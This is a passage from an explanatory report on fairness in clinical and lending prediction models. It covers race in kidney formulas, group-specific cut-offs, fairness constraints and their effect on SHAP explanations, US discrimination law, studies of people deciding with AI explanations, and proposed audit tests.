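The care-management algorithm never used race, but some medical formulas did. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 2009, American laboratories widely used a formula that multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so the multiplier could delay care. Patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the multiplier got 20.9 and could not start yet.

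In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. Inker and colleagues developed it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021) and compared the formulas with direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 people. These are the median errors, in the same units as the cut-off of 20.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
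|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Whether the new formula is fairer depends on the measure. Its errors are almost the same size in both groups but in opposite directions, so the difference between the groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. Black patients are now more likely to get an early diagnosis or referral, but also more likely to miss out on a drug that doctors withhold from people with weak kidneys. The reverse is true for other patients. The same study found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and the differences between groups smaller, still without using race.

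In January 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,000 people had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time, and that more than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant. Some would have received one anyway, so the number of transplants the correction caused is unknown. Only Black candidates had been subject to the multiplier, so correcting its effects required another rule that depended on race.

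UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in young children, went through a similar change. Doctors use it to decide when to take a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable for the child. Its first version used race. In 2020 its developers kept race in the model but added an alert for cases in which race decided the recommendation. The alert was a kind of explanation and didn't change any predictions. In 2022 the developers replaced race with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever.

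*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the first version with the 2022 version. Among 112 Black children, the 2022 version newly recommended a catheter for 27 and withdrew the recommendation for 7. Among 180 other children, it added 8 recommendations and withdrew 35. The share of true infections found became significantly more equal between the groups.

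The team also estimated how well the children would fare by weighting the value of each decision's possible results by their probability. On this measure, the gap between the groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007. Anderson and colleagues report that this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and conclude that fairer predictions did not bring fairer outcomes for patients. But they give the change as 0.0083 with a standard deviation of 0.0027. A change three standard deviations from zero would usually have a p-value of about 0.002, so the conclusion is doubtful until the mismatch is explained. They also based the value of each result on what an insurer or patient might pay, so cost again stands in for health.

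### Different cut-offs for different groups

A developer who wants equal results without changing the score can set a different cut-off for each group. The clinic from the first section flags patients who score at least 8 points, where chest pain is worth 10 and fatigue 4. It finds 80% of sick men but only 50% of sick women. Suppose the clinic lowers the cut-off for women to 4, so that fatigue alone is enough to flag them. Suppose also that half of all patients have fatigue, whether or not they are sick or have chest pain.

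| | Sick women found | Well women flagged | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 8 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Cut-off of 4 for women | 15 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The equal opportunity gap nearly closes, but more than half of the women without the illness now get a false alarm. Fatigue is unrelated to the illness in this example, so the lower cut-off is no better than flagging half of the remaining women at random. A separate cut-off can shift errors from one kind to another, but it can't add information that the score lacks.

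The rule is now openly unequal. A man and a woman who both have fatigue and no chest pain score 4, and the clinic flags only the woman. Yet their explanations are identical (−2.6 for chest pain and +2 for fatigue), because an explanation of the score doesn't cover the cut-off. The clinic could get the same decisions by adding 4 points to every woman's score and keeping one cut-off of 8, but SHAP would then give sex a contribution. An auditor should therefore explain the final decision as well as the score, or at least ask whether the cut-off varies.

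Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a method of this kind in 2016. It sets cut-offs for each group after the model is trained, deciding some cases at random where necessary, so that error rates match across groups. Germino and colleagues included it among the nine methods they ranked on nine datasets. These are the methods' average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Method | F1 | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | EDiff |
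|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.06 | 6.59 | 6.09 | 6.05 |
| Cut-offs by group | 7.75 | 3.67 | 3.41 | 5.10 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 5.09 | 3.91 | 3.61 | 6.96 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6.08 | 6.43 | 6.69 | 7.45 |

Exponentiated gradient trains a model repeatedly, penalizing mistakes more heavily when they widen the gap in outcomes, and ends with a random mixture of the resulting models. It made outcomes more equal but ranked worse than the ordinary network on EDiff, which measures how much explanations differ when only the protected attribute changes. Adversarial debiasing did even worse on EDiff and didn't clearly make outcomes more equal.

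The group cut-offs ranked best of the nine methods on equalized odds. They also ranked better than the ordinary network on EDiff, which is surprising because they treat groups differently by design. Their poor F1 might be the reason, since weak predictions leave less to explain. So some, but not all, ways of equalizing outcomes make a model's reasons less consistent.

### What outcome constraints do to explanations

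Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained four kinds of model on three prediction tasks: urinary infections in children, reoffending in the COMPAS data, and major bleeding in people who take anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat. They then retrained every model with exponentiated gradient to equalise error rates between Black people and everyone else.

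The constraint reduced the equalized odds gap, here the larger of the two differences in error rates, from 0.29–0.54 to 0.03–0.16 for urinary infections and from 0.31–0.40 to 0.03–0.07 for reoffending. The bleeding models had gaps of at most 0.08 to begin with.

To see whether the models' reasoning had changed, the researchers ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP contributions before and after applying the constraint. They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Each cell gives the result for Black people first and everyone else second.

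| Model | Urinary infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.96, 0.86 | 0.72, 0.87 | 0.94, 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.57, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.92, 0.76 |

The rankings changed most in the neural networks and least in logistic regression. They often changed by different amounts in the two groups, so a doctor who had learned which symptoms most influenced the old model's predictions might be wrong about the new model, and more wrong for one group of patients than the other.

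Many of the changes are small, though. The infection data have only seven features, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.96, and three such swaps lower it to 0.89. Anderson and Visweswaran mark that 0.89 as a significant difference between the rankings. They test whether the correlation could be zero. With seven features, the test often can't rule that out even when the rankings are very similar, so failing to rule it out is not evidence that the rankings differ.

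The largest change was in the neural network for urinary infections, but the share of infections it found also fell from 53% to 1%. Its error rates became more equal because it almost never predicted an infection, and the new ranking is for a model that no hospital would use.

The bleeding results have a different problem. Only 2.3% of the 24,468 patients (about 560) had a major bleed, but the published precision, recall and accuracy for logistic regression imply that about half of the 15,959 test cases were bleeds. The researchers probably balanced the data by copying cases or generating artificial ones. If they did so before separating the test data, the more flexible models could have memorised training patients and then been tested on near-copies of them, which would explain why those models reached 98% to 99% accuracy while logistic regression reached 68%. The stable rankings on this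 task are therefore weak evidence that outcome constraints do not change explanations.

The reoffending results are the most useful of the three, but retraining a neural network from a new random start can reorder its features even without the constraint, and the study doesn't measure how much. The study also compares each group with itself before and after the constraint, so it can't show whether the model's reasons for the two groups became more alike.

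In *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, Yang and Howe (2024) averaged the feature attributions within each group and found that the averages can differ even when a model's outcomes are fair, as the cancelling contributions in an earlier section would suggest. They used this difference as a penalty, called GroupWise Attribution Divergence, and compared it with existing penalties on unequal outcomes. Penalising unequal outcomes also tended to make the groups' explanations more alike, although this isn't mathematically guaranteed. Using both penalties improved on either alone, and the explanation penalty tended to preserve accuracy.

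This seems to conflict with the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which training for parity made models favour the disadvantaged group and fail a consistency test. Both results could occur with the lender from the earlier examples. Its two groups have average incomes of $55,000 and $45,000, so income adds 10 points more to the richer group's average score. If the lender halves the weight it gives income, the differences in average scores and in reasons both halve. If it instead gives the poorer group a 10-point bonus, the average scores become equal, but the groups still differ by 10 points on income and now differ by 10 in the other direction on the bonus. Parity training can produce either change, and which one it produces probably depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart and how useful the unequal feature is.

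In image models, too, training for fairer outcomes changes what a model relies on. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues mapped the image regions that influence a prediction and found that successful debiasing systematically changed which regions the models relied on.

### Which fairness should come first

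Germino and colleagues argue that a developer who must choose between treating people alike and making results equal should treat people alike, partly because of incentives. Suppose a lender penalises debt and rewards education more heavily for women than for men. A woman then has a reason to avoid debt and study for longer even if her income suffers, while a man can concentrate on earning. Equal approval rates would not remove this difference. Their guiding principle is that otherwise identical men and women should have the same chance of acceptance. A man excluded by a stricter cut-off for men did not cause the difference between the groups and can't change it.

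Germino's team accepts that some unequal treatment may be necessary to correct for social bias, and aims for the smallest amount that makes results fair.

The opposing argument is that the records themselves can reflect discrimination. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay loans. A lender that treats every repayment record alike will carry that discrimination into its own decisions. Criminal records, similarly, partly reflect past bias in policing.

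Equal error rates don't solve this, because they are calculated as if the recorded outcome were correct. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, by Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), notes that a model can satisfy equalized odds and still preserve a bias in the labels. The care-management algorithm could have had equal error rates in predicting high costs and still have passed over sick Black patients.

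On this view, the phrase "similar people" is also misleading. The algorithm treats a Black patient and a white patient with the same expected costs as similar, but on average the Black patient is sicker. Treating them alike is consistent only if similarity is measured by cost rather than illness.

Supporters of consistent treatment can reasonably reply that we should correct the records and then apply one rule to everyone. Obermeyer's team did this and removed most of the measured bias without using race as an input. Wang's team came to prefer a similar approach after varying biased data and biased reasoning separately. Compensating a whole group is also imprecise. Adding $1,801 to every Black patient's predicted cost would correct the average, but it would add too much for Black patients with good access to care, too little for those with the worst access, and nothing for a white patient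 who couldn't get to a clinic.

The other side can answer that a better record often doesn't exist. A hospital can check its cost predictions against blood tests, but a court has no list of the crimes that police never detected. Until someone finds a better measure, a uniform rule continues to disadvantage the people whom past injustice has already disadvantaged. Correcting some errors also requires taking group membership into account, as with the transplant waiting times.

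Kusner and Loftus propose using a causal model, a map of which factors influence which others. A developer can then ask whether a decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group from the start, including any effects on their schooling, income or access to care. EDiff, by contrast, changes only one entry in the record. The causal approach could justify treating two people with different records alike when discrimination accounts for the difference. But several causal models can fit the same data and may give different answers, so people would often end up disputing which model is right instead of what is fair.

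Equal results can also come from serving one group worse. The clinic could close its equal opportunity gap by missing half of the sick men. Hoche and colleagues distinguish the egalitarian goal of shrinking the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups from the maximin goal of doing as well as possible for the worst-served group, whatever happens to the difference. Missing more sick men would serve the first goal but not the second. They also note that some differences have biological causes and call for caution in using the model rather than a correction.

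In medicine, it is usually better to fix the model's prediction target first, because a direct measure of illness often exists and using it doesn't require treating two patients with the same record differently. The conflict between equal rules and equal results is harder to avoid in criminal justice, where the labels are in doubt. More faithful explanations would not resolve it, because people disagree about what the records mean.

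### The legal counterpart in the United States

American discrimination law contains both ideas. Anderson and Visweswaran describe disparate treatment as treating people differently because they belong to a protected group, and disparate impact as disproportionate harm from a rule that seems neutral. The clinic's separate cut-off for women is an example of disparate treatment, and a score based on cost could be an example of disparate impact.

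Disparate treatment and disparate impact correspond only loosely to procedural consistency and outcome fairness, though. Disparate treatment generally requires intent or an explicit classification, so it may not cover a neural network that happens to weigh debt differently for men and women. Disparate impact law doesn't require equal results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act lets an employer defend an unequal result by showing that the practice behind it is job-related and necessary for the business. A worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

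The law also limits how an employer can equalise results. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. The ruling left employers freer to design a fair test in advance than to change the results afterwards. By that reasoning, choosing a better prediction target should be safer than adding points for one group.

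As of late 2026, Title VII still allows both kinds of claim, but the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give such cases low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop disparate impact from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

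An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own cases under Title VII. Patients have a weaker position under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers hospitals with federal funding, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under it over disparate impact. That leaves enforcement to federal agencies. Some states have added protections. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally.

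## When a person decides with the explanation in hand

Explanations can also work through the people who use a model, without changing the model. A doctor, loan officer or parole board can read the reasons for a recommendation, see that one of them is biased, and override the recommendation.

Showing a person the model's explanation can narrow a gap between groups only if the person notices a reason that may be biased and judges correctly whether it is. The person must then override the wrong recommendations and keep the right ones.

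The doctor at the clinic probably won't notice a problem. The explanation for a tired woman's score lists "no chest pain, −2.6" and "fatigue, +2". It doesn't mention sex, and chest pain is a sensible thing to ask about. To spot the problem, the doctor would need to know that sick women have chest pain less often than sick men, which an explanation of one patient's score doesn't show. Explanations can also describe the model less accurately for one group than for another, so a biased reason might not appear.

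Judging a suspicious reason is hard too. If the list included "woman, −1", the doctor couldn't tell from the number whether the model had learned a real difference in risk or copied a bias from old records.

Now suppose the clinic tells its doctors that the model misses too many sick women. Of the 86 women it doesn't flag, 10 are sick, but nothing in the explanations sets those 10 apart. Like the lower cut-off for women, overriding some of these recommendations at random would find a few more sick women but give many well ones a false alarm. To choose better than at random, the doctors need information that the model didn't use.

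*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on why explanations rarely improve AI-advised decisions, also reports that lists of important features seldom help people tell when to follow the AI, and that in many experiments explanations made them worse at it. One danger is overreliance, or following the AI even when it is wrong.

### Overriding because of a highlighted word

Most early research on people making decisions with AI explanations asked them whether the system seemed fair. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl noted in *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that few studies checked whether people's decisions became fairer. The final version of their paper, *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), measured both perceived fairness and the fairness of decisions. Participants had to work out someone's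 occupation from a short biography. They were given an AI's recommendation and an explanation that highlighted either words associated with gender or words relevant to the job.

The explanations changed how fair people thought the AI was, and that perception was related to how often they followed it. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than those made when the highlighted words were relevant to the job.

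Suppose a model labels a female surgeon as a nurse and highlights "she". A reader who suspects bias may change the answer to "surgeon", but might do the same for a woman who really is a nurse. If the model highlights "patients" instead, the reader has no reason to object, and the wrong label stays. Schoeffer and colleagues found that when explanations looked relevant to the task, people relied on the AI in a way that reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes. They conclude that feature-based explanations do not reliably make outcomes fairer.

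Penalties that train a model to rely less on words such as "she" will make its explanations look more relevant, so people may be less likely to question any stereotyped errors that remain.

### Seeing gender, or only a college

A person may find it easier to spot bias when the model uses gender openly than when it uses a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues compared the two cases in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), with 350 people recruited online in the United States. Each person judged whether 20 loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a deliberately biased model. In every batch of ten applicants, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.67.

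In one version of the task, the model and the participants saw each applicant's gender. In the other, they saw the applicant's college instead, and some colleges were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the recommendation.

After ten applicants, the team told everyone that the model had failed the 80% rule. Some people in the college version also learned which colleges were associated with women. The table shows the change in each result, with approvals in percentage points. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

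| Version and what changed | Rating of the AI's fairness | Women approved | Men approved | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: explanations added | −0.89 | −13 | −4 (n.s.) | Fell |
| Gender: bias warning, with explanations | −0.01 (n.s.) | +8 | +2 (n.s.) | n.s. |
| College: explanations added | +0.11 (n.s.) | −7 | 0 (n.s.) | Fell |
| College: both warnings, no explanations | −0.42 | +8 (n.s.) | +1 (n.s.) | n.s. |
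| College: both warnings, with explanations | −0.66 | +10 | −3 (n.s.) | Rose |

In the gender version, explanations helped people recognise that the model was unfair to women, but they approved fewer women than people who saw no explanations. Noticing the bias was not enough to correct it, even though some participants wrote that they were trying to ignore gender.

In the college version, participants didn't notice the bias, but explanations still made their decisions less equal. Participants without explanations judged the colleges by their own impressions. Those with explanations tended to adopt the model's view, and some wrote that a women's college wasn't good, although the study used colleges with similar national rankings. A warning about the bias didn't persuade everyone, and one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

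Goyal and colleagues conclude that the warnings worked best alongside explanations, but the evidence for this is weak. With warnings, women's approvals rose by 10 points among people who saw explanations and by 8 points among those who didn't. The group without explanations was also smaller (48 people against 69), so a similar change was less likely to be statistically significant. People who had seen explanations also started from a lower approval rate for women, which left more room for an increase. The disparate impact ratio did not differ significantly between people who had both explanations and warnings and people who had neither, so the warnings may have done little more than undo the harm from the explanations.

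In every condition, people working with the model still made more equal decisions than the model did alone. But the team measured only demographic parity between the groups. To imitate biased records, they had also assigned genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time. Agreeing with the biased model could therefore count as accurate, which may be why explanations raised accuracy but made approvals less equal.

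Goyal and colleagues cite a rental housing experiment by Xinru Wang, Liang and Yin in which explanations made people's decisions less fair, even after the AI's predictions and explanations were no longer available.

### Skin disease and skin tone

Skin diagnosis has right answers that are less open to dispute. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues gave AI advice to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. Each person judged 12 photographs, split equally between patients with light and dark skin. The public had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The doctors had a much harder task, which was to name the disease without a list of options.

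The team had trained the models to perform similarly across skin tones. The melanoma model was 2.1 points more accurate on light skin than on dark, compared with 9.1 points after ordinary training. This is how people did without and with its advice:

| | Accuracy | Gap between light and dark skin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 69.7% → 75.8% | 3.3 → 1.7 |
| Doctors | 11.5% → about 33% | 4.6 → 2.9 |

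The evidence that AI advice narrowed the two gaps is weak, although both were reported as smaller afterward. For the public, the gap was statistically significant before the advice but not after it, which doesn't show that the change was significant. The direct test of the change found no significant effect in either group, and the result listed for the public is a slight widening of 0.6 points, which contradicts the reported narrowing.

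The size of the doctors' improvement also depends on how it is measured. Before the advice, they were right about 14% of the time on light skin and 9% on dark, a ratio of roughly 1.5. Afterwards, they were right about 34% and 32% of the time, a ratio of 1.1. The gap in percentage points shrank by only about a third, but the relative difference nearly disappeared.

These results combine all the kinds of explanation in the study, including a version with only a prediction and a confidence level, so they can't show that explanations narrowed the gap. Everyone also used models trained for fairness, so the study has no comparison with people who used an ordinary model.

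Arithmetic suggests the difference would matter. If someone follows the model in half of all cases, regardless of whether it is right, the resulting gap will be halfway between their own and the model's. Someone with a gap of 3.3 points would move to 2.7 with the fairer melanoma model but to 6.2 with the ordinary one, if both the person and the model were worse on dark skin. Xu and colleagues describe a related result by Groh and colleagues, in which accurate advice reduced doctors' disparities between skin tones, while advice from a model that was right only 47% of the time increased them.

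### How explanations can widen a gap

The dermatology study compared the prediction alone with three kinds of explanation. One was a heat map of the image regions that influenced the model's prediction, and another showed similar photographs. For the third, the language model GPT-4V received the photograph and the diagnosis and wrote a justification, even when the diagnosis was wrong. This justification may sound plausible without reflecting how the first model reached its diagnosis.

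The table gives the change in the public's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written justification | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written justifications made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They helped most overall because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. If it had been right less than about 58% of the time, the prediction alone would have helped more.

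The averages hide that a more persuasive explanation can improve diagnoses for two groups of patients and still widen the gap between them. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients with light skin and 70% of those with dark skin, and that the gains and losses in the table apply to both groups. A plain prediction would then raise diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 points for light skin and 1.6 for dark, adding 4.6 points to the gap. A written justification would raise it by 10.0 and 3.1 points, adding 6.9.

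The doctors seemed much less vulnerable, since wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, and found that medical students relied on the AI more than doctors did. But the doctors named the right disease only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had few correct answers to lose. The study would need an easier task to show that doctors can resist bad advice.

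Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians' accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, when they were given the prediction alone. It rose by 17.7 points with a written justification, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other experiments with clinicians have had mixed results on whether explanations add anything to a prediction. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations cut it further, to 14.3 days, but that change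 was not significant.

Clinicians in the ultrasound study responded very differently to explanations, which the averages don't show. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The explanations also made the clinicians more confident, without significantly changing their trust in the model or their reliance on it. A hospital therefore can't tell from a clinician's confidence whether an explanation has improved the decision. The same explanation may also help one patient and harm another, depending on which clinician reads it.

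### When people's decisions did become fairer

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a parole experiment, in which explanations designed to highlight racial bias in the AI's recommendations reduced bias in people's decisions and slightly improved performance. Racial bias seemed harder to suppress than bias between the sexes, even though the explanations targeted race. The paper also warns designers that their choice of fairness criterion is likely to affect how people behave.

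Like Goyal's warnings, the parole explanations describe a pattern of bias, which a list of the features behind one decision can't reveal. In Goyal's loan experiment, too, decisions became more equal after people learned how the model treated women. But practice may explain part of that change, because the warnings came between two rounds of decisions and every group was warned before the second.

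Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's, because seeing the advice first tended to make people more deferential. However, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in their experiments.

Even after a warning, the clinic's doctors can't tell which 10 of the 86 unflagged women are sick. Suppose the clinic gives every unflagged woman and man a blood test that detects 90% of cases. The test would find 9 of the 10 missed women and about 7 of the 8 missed men, so the clinic would identify 95% of sick women and about 98% of sick men. This would take 148 tests and produce some false alarms. The equal opportunity gap would shrink from 0.30 to about 0.03, and no doctor would have to detect bias in an explanation.

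## Tests that tell fairer outcomes from more consistent reasons

Suppose a hospital retrains a model to reason about men and women in the same way. Afterwards, the model's explanations for the two groups look more alike and its error rates are closer together. The hospital still can't conclude that the change in explanations caused the change in error rates. The training may also have penalised unequal errors, or the model may have stopped predicting anything useful.

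Popoola and Sheppard's survey gives the most detailed audit guidance so far, based on five axioms. Similar people should get similar explanations, changing only a person's protected attribute should not change the explanation, and explanations should have the same overall distribution in every group. People in every group should also find it similarly difficult to act on an explanation, and be equally able to understand it.

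The audit has six steps. The auditor measures outcome gaps, compares explanations between groups, and compares each person's explanation with the one given for an altered copy of their record. The auditor then checks how hard it would be for people in each group to reverse a refusal, repeats the tests on later data, and asks people from the affected groups what they understood.

These steps can find unfairness in a finished model, but they can't show which part of an intervention produced a change, and they rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. An audit of an explanation-based intervention needs seven tests of its own.

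### Reporting reasons, outcomes and predictions together

In an invented example, an emergency department uses a neural network to flag patients for urgent care. The hospital tests the model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and counts as urgent the 300 of each sex whom a doctor later admitted. The model flags 240 of the urgent men (80%) and 210 of the urgent women (70%), so its equal opportunity gap is 0.10.

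The hospital should first report measures of the model's reasons, outcomes and predictive performance before and after any intervention. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 70% of these patients and have no gap in error rates, but its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the labels beyond chance, would be 0. Chiang and colleagues recommend reporting kappa beside every fairness result and rejecting any fairness gain that comes with a collapse in predictive performance. The hospital could decide in advance to reject any version whose kappa falls by more than 0.05.

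The report must also say how it measures reasons, because some measures are much stricter than others. The "equal treatment" condition in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), like the one from Mougan's team, covers the whole distribution of attributions, so a model can fail it even if it gives the same reasons for matched men and women.

### Training four versions

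The second test separates the effect of the explanation penalty from the effects of other changes. The hospital trains one version with no intervention, one with only the explanation penalty, one with only a penalty on unequal outcomes, and one with both. In the invented example, the explanation penalty compares matched men and women.

Each of the two contribution rows in the table gives a feature's average contribution for urgent men minus its average contribution for urgent women, measured with Integrated Gradients. No other feature's average contribution differs between the sexes, so attribution disparity is the sum of the absolute values of these two differences.

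| | No intervention | Explanation penalty | Outcome penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent men found, of 300 | 240 | 237 | 234 | 231 |
| Urgent women found, of 300 | 210 | 213 | 228 | 225 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| False alarms for men, of 700 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| False alarms for women, of 700 | 70 | 70 | 91 | 77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
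| Contribution of arriving by ambulance | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.32 | +0.10 |
| Contribution of sex | +0.10 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| Attribution disparity | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Decisions that change with recorded sex, of 2,000 | 30 | 0 | 78 | 12 |

The outcome penalty reduced the gap from 0.10 to 0.02 without the explanation penalty, which by itself reduced it only to 0.08. A hospital that compared only the first and last versions would see the gap fall to 0.02 while the reasons became more alike, and might credit the explanation penalty for the drop.

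Even that small reduction may be noise. The hospital tests all four versions on the same patients, so it can count those whose result changed. Suppose the version with the explanation penalty finds 6 urgent cases among women that the first version missed, and misses 3 that the first version found. Among men, it finds 3 that the first version missed and misses 6 that the first version found. The gap shrinks by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.05, which includes no change.

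Suppose the outcome penalty gains 24 urgent women and loses 6, and gains 6 urgent men and loses 12. The resulting reduction of 0.08 has an interval from 0.04 to 0.12. An analyst who treated the two versions' results as separate samples would get an interval from −0.02 to 0.18. Because that interval includes zero, the analyst could wrongly conclude that the penalty might have had no effect.

The comparison is fair only if each version gets the same amount of tuning, which was not the case in the study by Özbulak and colleagues. It also needs error rates by group for every version, which Talukdar and colleagues did not report in their four-way comparison.

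The hospital could try 25 settings for each version. The version with both penalties would combine five strengths of one with five of the other, and each version with a single penalty would use 25 strengths of that penalty. The version with no intervention could use 25 learning rates. Before looking at the test patients, the hospital would choose one setting for each version by applying the same rule to validation data.

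A test should also train each version of the model, with and without the penalty, several times. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions are volatile when researchers retrain the same kind of network from a different random start. If two models trained without the penalty differ in attribution disparity by 0.12, a fall from 0.40 to 0.28 may have nothing to do with the penalty.

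### Finding reasons that cancel, and decisions that depend on sex

The third test, the cancellation ratio, measures how far differences in reasons offset each other in the average score. It is 0.90 for the version with only the outcome penalty. In that version, arriving by ambulance still favours men by 0.32, and the model has learned to offset this by counting sex in women's favour by 0.26, so its reasons became less alike even as its outcomes became more equal.

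With both penalties, the model can't make much use of sex, so it relies less on ambulance arrival instead. The outcome gap is the same as with the outcome penalty alone, but the reasons are much more alike. This could be a good argument for the explanation penalty, even though it did not make the outcomes more equal.

The fourth test is a counterfactual swap. The auditor changes the recorded sex, keeps everything else the same, runs the model again and counts the decisions that change. The test doesn't require an explanation method. With the outcome penalty alone, 78 of the 2,000 decisions depend on recorded sex, up from 30 with no intervention.

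The auditor should count changes in both directions, because they can cancel out in an average. If swapping the person's group added 39 flags and removed 39, the overall flag rate would stay the same. When the input is text, the auditor also has to change every word that reveals the person's group, including names and pronouns.

The race alert in the 2020 version of UTICalc was a swap test of this kind. According to Anderson and colleagues, the calculator recommended taking a sample when the estimated risk was 2% or more, so the alert applied to children whose recorded race determined whether they reached that threshold.

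If swapping an entry changes no decisions, the model isn't using that entry directly, at least for the people in the test, but its outcomes can still be unequal. The version with only the explanation penalty passes this test perfectly and still misses more women than men.

### Measuring the reasons with another method

Training against one kind of explanation can make that explanation look better without changing the model's reasoning much. The fifth test therefore measures the reasons with a method not used in training. Wang and colleagues did this by training on gradients and scoring with SHAP.

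In the invented example, the hospital used Integrated Gradients in training. Suppose SHAP gives attribution disparities of 0.42, 0.30, 0.57 and 0.16 for the four versions, in the order of the table. These are close to the Integrated Gradients figures, so the result doesn't depend on the attribution method used in training. If SHAP had still given 0.42 for the version with the explanation penalty, the hospital could not rely on the drop that Integrated Gradients showed.

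When two explanation methods disagree, the auditor first has to check that they measured the same thing. Sarpong and Commey advise confirming that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing how each treats a feature whose value it leaves out. They argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods also share a baseline. Otherwise, two correct methods can give different numbers. It is a more serious problem if a single method ranks features differently each time it runs on the same model with the same settings.

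Proxies make disagreement more likely, as happened with the two versions of SHAP at the clinic. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlation between features can cause disagreement even when a feature has a simple linear effect.

A method's record on other models is also a poor guide to how well it will work on a new one. *Position* (2026) argues that the stability of an explanation depends on the combination of model and method, and cites medical imaging results that were rarely reproducible across types of network. An auditor can test a method by training a copy of the model in question with a known bias, such as extra points for every man, and checking whether the method detects it.

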